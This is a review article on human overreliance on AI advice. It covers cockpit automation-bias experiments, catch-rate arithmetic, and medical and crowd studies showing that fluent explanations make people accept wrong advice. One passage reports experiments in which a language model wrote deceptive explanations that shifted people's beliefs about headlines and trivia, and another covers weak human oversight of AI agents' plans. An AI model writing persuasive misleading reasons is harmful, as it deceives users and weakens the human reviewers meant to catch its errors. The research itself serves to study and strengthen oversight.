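# Explanations, cognitive forcing and other safeguards against overreliance on AI advice

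## What overreliance is and how experiments measure it

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a program may suggest a category for a mammogram before a radiologist makes the diagnosis, or a language model may name the likely illness before a physician orders tests. An AI agent that submits finished work for approval also leaves the decision to a person. Institutions keep a person in this role largely because they expect someone to notice when the AI is wrong.

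Overreliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, and people who do this often fail to notice. Underreliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, case by case.

All these terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people's behaviour does not always match it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the right advice.

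Underreliance can be as harmful as overreliance. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* collects cases where a person and an AI together did worse than the AI alone, including baggage screening, face matching and fake review detection. In one lung cancer diagnosis study it cites, experienced radiologists were about 60% accurate and the AI was 80% accurate. Telling people to distrust AI may therefore just replace overreliance with underreliance.

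Appropriate reliance also requires that a person can find some difference between the AI's right and wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues point out that without such a difference, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average, and never if it is worse, rather than judge case by case. Much of the work on safeguards tries to make that difference easier to find, and the first remedy researchers proposed was to have the AI explain its advice.

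The older term "automation bias" refers to one possible cause of overreliance, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of looking for and weighing other information. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a lax attitude that training or stricter procedures would fix, when several different mechanisms can produce the same error. It is safest to use the word to describe the outcome without assuming a cause.

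### The cockpit experiments

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the set-up and counts in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, and at the same time had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

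Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail, and said that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. Six times it gave no prompt, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. Following a wrong instruction is a commission error. Students with the aid made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six, and only one student made none, although the correct information was on the same screen.

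The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the students without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper leads with the finding that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of the whole session.

Skitka's group also tested remedies in a follow-up with 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did printing the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Training that told students they must verify the instructions did not significantly reduce errors. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed (2.59 out of six, against 3.84 after ordinary training) but had no effect on omissions.

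Professional pilots also overrelied on automated advice in an experiment described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine based on the message. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

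### The standard experiment

Experiments with AI advice mostly follow the same design as the students' flights. The researchers choose tasks with known answers, such as judging whether a hotel review is genuine, so that they can mark every decision as right or wrong. They then set the share of wrong advice, either by picking cases on which a real model errs or by writing the advice themselves. One group does the tasks with the advice, and another does the same tasks without it. The second group's performance is the unaided baseline.

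Experimenters can easily leave out the baseline, which is how well people do without advice, but they need it to judge how much harm wrong advice does. Suppose people accept 60% of the wrong advice in an experiment. The advice did great harm if they would have got nearly all of those cases right alone, but little if they would have got most of them wrong anyway.

The design of these experiments limits what they can show about working life. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to anything they knew, and seven simulated the AI. The most common measure, used in 16 of the studies, was the accuracy of the final decision, which on its own can hide the effect that an experiment is meant to detect.

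### Accuracy and the catch rate

Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let q1 be the person's accuracy on those cases, and q0 the person's accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong. Then

accuracy = p × q1 + (1 − p) × q0

The catch rate, q0, is the share of cases with a wrong AI answer in which the person's final judgment is correct. Researchers also compute q0 for unaided people, who never saw the AI's answers, by measuring how often they were right on the cases the AI got wrong.

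In an invented example, the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without advice, people answer correctly in 80% of the cases the AI gets right (q1 = 0.80) and 50% of the cases it gets wrong (q0 = 0.50). With advice, q1 rises to 0.95 and q0 falls to 0.20.

| | Unaided | With advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct where the AI is right (90 cases) | 72 | 85.5 |
| Correct where the AI is wrong (10 cases) | 5 | 2 |
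| Accuracy over all 100 cases | 77% | 87.5% |

The advice clearly improves accuracy, but the person now catches only two of the AI's ten errors, down from five. The 87.5% accuracy is the right measure if the person is there to do a job with the AI's help. A person who is there to review the AI should be judged by the number of errors caught, since catching them is the reason for having a reviewer.

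Which procedure is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that approving a wrong answer is L times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Per 100 answers, people with advice approve 8 wrong ones and reject 4.5 right ones, for a total harm of 8L + 4.5. Without advice, they approve 5 wrong ones and reject 18 right ones, for a total of 5L + 18. Working without advice therefore does less harm when L exceeds 4.5. If approving a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, for example, people do better without advice, even though their accuracy is 77% rather than 87.5%.

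The formula also shows why the problem gets harder to see as AI improves. If p = 0.99 and the catch rate falls from 0.50 to zero, accuracy drops by half a percentage point, which few experiments could detect.

The cockpit data have this structure. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, students with it responded correctly to 83.03 on average, and students without it to 71.85. Subtracting these figures from the totals gives 5.64 correct responses with the aid and 11.83 without it on the twelve events where the aid failed. The catch rate fell from about 99% to 47%, while overall accuracy rose by five points.

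The same pattern appears with newer AI systems. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is safe. They took the majority answer of three raters and tested two forms of AI help. In one, raters saw three candidate answers with reasons, and their accuracy on questions that the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In the other, the model split the question into parts and filled in most of them, and accuracy on the questions it got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. These drops were barely visible in overall accuracy, which was 62.5% unaided and 61.7% and 64.5% with the two forms of help. The comparisons do not establish cause, so the exact sizes of the drops deserve some caution, but the drops are large.

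A catch rate should be reported alongside q1, because anyone can avoid accepting wrong advice by ignoring all advice, and the resulting loss appears in q1. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It separately measures the loss from failing to distinguish between when following it is wise and when it is not.

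Without separate results for right and wrong advice, a general increase in following the AI can look like better judgment. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and participants correctly overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper cautions against reading the gain as a better ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

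The number of possible answers in a task matters when comparing studies. If there are two, rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer, so the rate of overreliance is 1 − q0. If there are more, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and give a different wrong answer, which is not overreliance but does not correct the error either.

### Answers before and after the advice

A person whose final answer matches the AI's may have adopted it or may have held the same view from the start. To distinguish these cases, Schemmer and colleagues have participants answer, see the AI's advice, then answer again. They keep only the cases in which either the first answer or the advice was correct, but not both, and compute two ratios.

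*Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of final answers that are still right when the first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

The full set of combinations, adapted from the review by Raees and Papangelis, looks like this for a task with two possible answers:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Case-by-case label | Schemmer and colleagues' measure |
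| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | relative AI reliance: success |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | relative AI reliance: failure |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | relative self-reliance: success |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | relative self-reliance: failure |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
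| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted |

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a text classifier with 86% accuracy, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. In the control group of 100 people, who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. These people mostly kept their first answers. The researchers call this severe underreliance, though some reluctance to switch seems reasonable when half the advice is wrong.

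For review, the rows outside the two ratios also matter, because relative self-reliance covers only the AI errors on which the person's initial answer was correct. When the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look, and the error usually stands. If the person never corrects an initially wrong answer, the catch rate is their initial accuracy on the AI's errors multiplied by relative self-reliance. In the invented example, an initial accuracy of 0.50 and a relative self-reliance of 0.40 give a catch rate of 0.20. A reviewer can therefore miss errors by knowing too little or by yielding too easily, and a safeguard that helps with one of these problems may not help with the other.

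Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used some version of this procedure. Committing to an answer first may change how a person treats the advice, and asking for an independent judgment first is itself one of the proposed safeguards. The resulting figures may therefore not carry over to an office where people see the AI's answer first.

### Physicians with flawed advice

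*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, suggests that professionals with training in AI are still prone to overreliance on its advice. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

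Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on the other three, their reasoning scores differed by about 23 points on the cases with errors, twice the unadjusted average difference.

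The Pakistani trial has no unaided baseline, because the control group also had AI advice, free of planted errors. It measures the difference in performance between people given good advice and people given bad advice. Some of that difference is the benefit of the good advice, so the trial can't show how much worse bad advice is than none. The same limit applies to a study of 27 radiologists described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right and 45.5% when it was wrong; for inexperienced readers the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without advice, and wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it.

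### Do long series of tasks create the problem?

Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (INTERACT 2023), raised the possibility that tedious studies cause some of the overreliance that researchers attribute to human judgment. Many of the experiments that found overreliance gave participants between 20 and 50 nearly identical tasks in a row. People get tired of the repetition and stop thinking.

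To test this, they had 47 participants read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options, with a model's prediction shown above the text. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong prediction, so that they could track overreliance over time. Some participants completed all ten blocks in one sitting, while others received one block at a time on their phones, at least an hour apart.

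Overreliance rose over the series by roughly one and a half percentage points per block in most conditions, and people spent progressively less time on each task. This fits the objection, but it would also fit people coming to trust the AI as they got used to it. The short sessions should have separated the two explanations, but they brought no clear improvement, and in one analysis the participants who had them overrelied more. Those participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the design may not have relieved the tedium. The study had 47 people across four conditions, and Zhang and colleagues call the question open.

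The objection probably applies more to the size of the effect than to its existence. In the single-sitting condition, the fitted rate of overreliance was already around 45% at the start, before fatigue could have had much effect. The Pakistani physicians had more than an hour for six cases, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Figures from crowd workers on their fortieth biography are a poor guide to how a specialist handles one difficult case, but they may be a better guide to screening work, where radiologists routinely read one mammogram after another.

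## How explanations make wrong advice more convincing

A physician who sees only the word "pneumonia" beside an X-ray has little basis for judging it. If the program also gives its reasons, the physician can check them against the image and the patient's history, and should be able to recognise a wrong answer when the reasons are flawed. Explanations were originally hoped to work as a safeguard in this way, and lawmakers came to share that hope. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, cite the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

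Explanations can help people reject wrong advice only if wrong answers come with worse reasons than right ones often enough to matter, and if people notice the difference. In most experiments, people who saw explanations accepted more of the advice overall, including more of the wrong advice.

### What each kind of explanation lets a reader check

Highlighted features are the oldest common kind of explanation. A program that judges whether a hotel review is fake might mark the words that counted most towards its verdict, and a lending program might list income and existing debts with a number showing how much each one influenced the decision. A reader can use this to check whether the program relied on something irrelevant, but not whether it gave the relevant features the right weight.

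A heat map, also called a saliency map, does the same for an image by colouring the regions that most affected the prediction. A radiologist can use it to check whether a prediction of pneumonia depended on the lungs or on a label in the corner of the film. But the map doesn't show why the coloured region suggests pneumonia rather than fluid.

A written rationale gives an argument for the answer. In one case that Khanna and colleagues used, a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack needed a drug to lower his blood fats. The language model GPT-4o chose atorvastatin, a statin. Its rationale listed his cholesterol and triglyceride results, compared them with the recommended levels, and gave the argument that statins come first for patients at such high risk. A rationale like this offers more to check than a heat map, because a reader can compare the figures with the patient's record and the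 argument with a treatment guideline. But checking the argument requires knowing the guideline or taking the time to look it up.

A rationale also need not describe how the model reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, define an explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, which may differ from why the model produced it. Some models also show a reasoning trace, the text they generate before answering. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that the models don't guarantee that a solution is correct, so people have to use such material to decide whether to trust it.

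### Right and wrong advice both gain acceptance

In 2021, before most people had used a language model, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In a 2023 trial published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians diagnose patients from written vignettes with the help of an AI model. Explanations in the form of marked-up images did not protect the clinicians from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

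Kim and colleagues tested written explanations from a language model by giving 308 people eight two-choice factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from "Theta", a fictitious AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants never learned which. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

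| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation alone lowered the catch rate (100% minus the last column) from 21.8% to 17.2%, while sources alone raised it to 31.8%. Adding an explanation to the sources reduced it to 23.1%, cancelling most of the gain from the sources.

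These catch rates are very low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong. In a pilot without AI, fewer than half of the 50 people answered each one correctly. Theta's wrong answers were often the ones people would have guessed anyway, which also explains why participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

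Khanna and colleagues found the same pattern among people who had studied the subject. They gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 written cases, each with five drugs to choose from. For each case, the students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4o's recommendation and divided the points again. About half the students also saw its reasoning. Accuracy was the average share of points given to the correct drug.

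When the recommendation was right, the reasoning raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the recommendation was wrong, the reasoning lowered accuracy by about a third, from 14.3% to 9.4%. The wrong recommendation itself did most of the harm, since the students had averaged 61.7% on ten unaided questions from the same test bank (though questions GPT-4o gets wrong are probably harder than average for students too).

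GPT-4o was right in 73% of the cases, so the reasoning still raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points. That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a student who put all 100 points on GPT-4o's recommendation every time would have scored about 73%, better than the average in any of the experiment's groups. Explanations brought the students closer to accepting all of the advice, which was a good strategy on this test.

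It is a poor strategy for someone whose job is to catch errors. Per 100 cases, the reasoning prevented about 4.6 mistakes when GPT-4o was right and added about 1.3 when it was wrong. If accepting a wrong drug is more than about 3.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the reasoning did more harm than good.

The results look even worse when split by the student's first choice. The figures are again the average share of points students put on the correct drug after the advice.

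| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| right | wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| wrong | right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| wrong | wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Students who started with the wrong drug gained a lot from good advice that came with reasons. But the students who could have caught GPT-4o's errors were mainly those who already had the right drug in mind, and the model's reasoning made them give up that answer more readily.

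Knowledge of the subject did not protect the students. Khanna and colleagues grouped them by the accuracy of their first choices and by their confidence. When the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy fell most among the more accurate but less confident students, from 22.4% to 10.0%. This was an exploratory analysis with small groups, and students who know little have less accuracy to lose when the AI is wrong. Practising clinicians may be better at resisting wrong advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to wrong AI help while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors.

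The size of the effect varies between experiments, and early reports can exaggerate it. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) traces one striking result, from experiments by Ruth Cohen and three colleagues. People caught 16.2% of the AI's errors when it gave fluent reasons and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. The first version of the paper had "The Persuasion Paradox" in its title. In August 2026, Cohen and her colleagues issued a revision under a new title, in which they report that the differences among the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

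*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a weaker effect. Written explanations raised reliance on the AI somewhat, and overall accuracy stayed about the same as with predictions alone, however persuasive the text was. People may still have caught fewer of the AI's errors, but the result counts against the idea that more persuasive writing always wins more agreement. Explanations raised acceptance in all the experiments described so far, and none found that written reasons alone helped people catch more errors.

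### Screening proposals without an answer key

Many professional judgments have no objectively correct answer. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied one such task at MIT Solve, a platform that runs competitions for social-impact ventures. Seventy-two experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 real submissions to a global health equity challenge to decide which should advance to the next round. In one condition they worked alone, in another they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the submission, and in a third they also saw a written rationale for the recommendation.

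The rationales made no significant difference to how often the screeners followed GPT-4 on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. On subjective criteria, which depend on opinion and gave the screeners less to check a rationale against, they followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when a rationale was included. Experts and volunteers responded alike.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners again followed the AI's recommendations more often when these came with rationales, but their decisions were no better than with recommendations alone. In this version, the researchers say only that rationales "may" lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

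Wright makes the stronger claim in the 2026 version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reporting that screeners who saw rationales were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, and that this substantially increased wrong rejections. A rejection counted as wrong if an independent expert panel thought the proposal should have advanced. Such errors are easy to miss outside an experiment because rejected proposals normally get no further chance to succeed.

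In the 2025 conference version of the paper, screeners with either form of AI help did better than screeners working alone, but Wright quotes the 2026 version as finding that only recommendations without explanations improved decisions. The higher compliance without any gain in quality appears in both versions and deserves more weight than the rise in wrong rejections, for which Wright gives no figure.

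### When the content gives the error away

Explanations are less convincing when they contradict themselves, as three of the twelve that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers did. One answered yes to a question about Brazil's share of South America's population, but its own figures, around 213 million of around 430 million people, or about half, implied that the answer was no. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Without any explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time, averaged over answers with and without sources. A self-contradictory explanation can therefore cancel the increase in agreement that explanations usually produce.

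ChatGPT produced these contradictions on its own in answering three questions, and something else about those questions may account for part of the difference. The explanations were also under 180 words and required no special knowledge. Kim and colleagues warn that contradictions may have little or no effect in long or technical text, where people are less likely to notice them.

Doctors reading X-rays also responded to what the explanations contained. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays. Most were not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 images. For each image, an AI program suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. They came alone for a quarter of the images, with a heat map for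 another quarter, with a written explanation for another, and with both for the rest.

Written explanations alone led to significant overreliance. Adding heat maps reduced it, and the combination was the most useful form of explanation in the study. Kayser and colleagues describe the two forms as complementary. One plausible reason is that readers could compare the text with the map. If the text describes a shadow on the left and the map highlights the right, readers can see the mismatch. Sources may have helped Kim's participants in the same way, by providing a second account that could conflict with the first.

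Before the experiment, three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the suggested finding was right. When a wrong suggestion came with a poor explanation, the explanation helped participants see the mistake, as originally hoped. But when a wrong suggestion came with a factually correct explanation, participants were more likely to follow it. For instance, an explanation may accurately describe a cloudy area in a lung even though the suggested cause is wrong, so checking each statement in the explanation would not reveal the mistake. Participants also did worse when a correct finding came with an inaccurate explanation.

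Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations that a language model wrote to mislead. Their 589 participants rated 20 statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", received feedback from an AI, and could then revise their ratings. The statements were trivia for some participants and news headlines for others. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict of true or false, and others also saw an explanation. In both groups the feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive.

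Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than deceptive verdicts alone. They raised belief in false headlines, lowered belief in true ones, and were more persuasive than honest explanations. This may be partly because an honest explanation can't change someone's belief much if they already lean towards the truth. Scoring well on cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first intuitive answer, did not reliably protect people.

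Participants did, however, find deceptive explanations less credible when the stated reason did not support the conclusion. A misleading explanation can give a reason that does support its conclusion and still consist largely of true statements. Danry and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that blames climate change on vaccine production and cites two laboratory processes, freeze-drying and chromatography. Vaccine makers do use both, but there is no evidence that either produces significant greenhouse gas emissions.

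To get explanations for wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. They found these explanations similar to what it wrote when simply asked the question, so a reader may not be able to tell from the text whether an explanation is a deliberate deception or an honest error.

### Why the reasons persuade

One theory is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that an AI is competent, so they trust it without examining its reasons. Danry and colleagues describe this as an oversimplified rule of thumb.

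Khanna and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked students, before each recommendation, how much they expected it to sharpen their judgment. Students in the groups that received reasoning expected about three points more on a 100-point scale, before reading the explanation for that case. But they had read explanations in earlier cases, so their expectations may partly reflect how convincing those were. In Kim's experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, which suggests that a missing explanation counted against the answer regardless of its merits.

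But the mere presence of an explanation does not fully account for its persuasiveness. Self-contradicting explanations persuade less than coherent ones, and invalid logic makes an explanation less convincing. Doctors also did not rely more on a text with a heat map than on the text alone, as the competence account would imply if two explanations look more competent than one. That account probably describes people who skim, or who lack the knowledge to judge the explanation's content.

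Another account is that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, so readers who judge an answer by the quality of its reasons can't tell whether it is right. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, explanations averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. With sources, they averaged 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones.

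Khanna and colleagues express this account mathematically. Suppose a student gives probability p to a drug before seeing that the AI recommends it, and the AI is right with probability μ. With five options, and the AI's errors spread evenly over the four wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives the student's new probability for that drug as

p × μ / (p × μ + (1 − p) × (1 − μ) / 4)

A student with no idea starts at p = 0.20 and should end at μ = 0.73. In the model, an explanation multiplies the p × μ terms by a weight, exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how much that sways the student. If the weight is 2, the student ends at 0.84 instead of 0.73. In the model, q is the same on average for right and wrong recommendations, so explanations make students more convinced of both.

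That assumption is open to question because the main results don't measure how good the explanations seemed, but the students' behaviour fits it fairly well. Khanna and colleagues inferred how accurate each student thought GPT-4o was from how far the student moved their points. Adding reasoning raised this implied accuracy by similar amounts whether the advice was right (from 83.9% to 88.2%) or wrong (from 75.8% to 79.2%). The paper's headline figure is that students treated the explained AI as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was, but 10.9 points of that excess trust were present without any explanation.

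The X-ray study shows a limit to the fluency account. Its explanations came from a smaller, purpose-built model and varied in factual quality, and the poor ones exposed some errors. Khanna and colleagues expect more capable language models to worsen the problem by writing more persuasive reasons for both right and wrong answers. Better models may also contradict themselves less often, and contradictions were the clue that helped Kim's participants most. These models should make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder to catch.

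Explanations may also direct people's attention to the reasons for an answer, so that they never look for reasons against it. In Kim's experiment, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question when a wrong answer came on its own, but only 27.6% did when it came with an explanation. Participants who saw an explanation spent no less time on the task, so impatience is not the obvious reason for the difference. The explanation seems to have made them feel less need to ask more. Wright quotes a similar conclusion from the 2026 version of the MIT Solve study, that rationales replaced "independent verification" with persuasive text, so screeners correctly overruled the AI less often.

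This account fits the medical students who had the right drug in mind and dropped it, since they presumably had their own reasons before they read GPT-4o's. It is also the hardest of the three to confirm, because greater trust could equally explain why people wanted fewer follow-up questions. A proper test would have to record what people looked at and which counter-evidence they missed.

The early draft by Lane and colleagues includes records of screeners' mouse activity. Screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to overrule the recommendation, especially when it came with a rationale. They may have clicked more because they already had doubts, or a rationale about checkable facts may have given them a list of things to check, which is how explanations were meant to work.

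Source clicks in Kim's experiment support the same conclusion. Participants who opened at least one source caught 37.0% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Explanations may have discouraged people from checking, since participants opened sources slightly less often when there was also an explanation, though that difference was not statistically significant. With or without an explanation, most participants opened no sources (189 of the 308 overall).

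## What makes people check: the effort it takes and the reward for it

Most of the people in Kim's experiment opened no sources, although a click would have taken a few seconds. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it, perhaps without being aware of it, rather than having a fixed bias towards accepting a machine's answers. They point out that people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss, where a mistake would have serious consequences. If they are right, people should overrely less when checking gets easier or when a right answer matters more to them.

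### Accept, check or work alone

A person with AI advice and an explanation has three options: accept the advice, check the explanation, or ignore both and do the task alone. Let p be the chance that the AI is right, a the person's accuracy when working alone, and V how much more a right answer is worth to the person than a wrong one. Let E be the effort of doing the task alone and C the effort of checking the explanation, both in the same units as V. Assume that checking always shows whether the advice is right, and that anyone who finds a mistake then does the task alone. On average, the three options are worth

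accept = p × V

check = (p + (1 − p) × a) × V − C − (1 − p) × E

work alone = a × V − E

In an invented example, the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 95% of the time. All amounts are in cents, and the best option in each row is in bold.

| Situation | Accept | Check | Work alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy task (E = 0.5), clear explanation (C = 0.5), V = 10 | 8.0 | **9.3** | 9.0 |
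| Hard task (E = 5), clear explanation (C = 0.5), V = 10 | 8.0 | **8.4** | 4.5 |
| Hard task (E = 5), laborious explanation (C = 5), V = 10 | **8.0** | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task (E = 5), laborious explanation (C = 5), V = 50 | 40.0 | **43.5** | 42.5 |

The explanation hardly matters on the easy task, because the person would do the work anyway. On the hard task, a clear explanation makes checking worthwhile, but a laborious one does not. In the third row, the person is more accurate than the AI but still accepts all of its errors, unless the reward is larger.

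Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the condition for the simpler choice between accepting and working alone. Accepting pays whenever

p ≥ a − E / V

For the hard task at 10 cents, the right-hand side is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, so the person does better to accept as long as the AI is right at least 45% of the time. This is true even if the person is unbiased and well informed. But V includes only what the person gains, which may be far less than what a patient or an employer loses from an error.

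### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 people recruited online. Participants saw mazes with four exits and had to pick the only one that could be reached from the starting point. Easy mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

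In the first study, 340 people solved mazes with the AI's suggestions, half of them with highlighted paths and half without. In the second, another 170 people saw the path as written directions (such as "left, up, right") beside the maze. In the fourth, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

| Comparison | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
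| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium maze minus easy maze, no explanation | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| No explanation minus highlighted path, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation minus highlighted path, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation minus highlighted path, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions minus highlighted path, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
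| Written directions minus highlighted path, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| One-cent bonus minus 50-cent bonus, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These figures are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. If they are log-odds, as their size suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion on a hard maze were between five and six times as high without the highlighted path as with it. On the same assumption, the odds were about two and a half times as high with a one-cent reward as with a 50-cent one.

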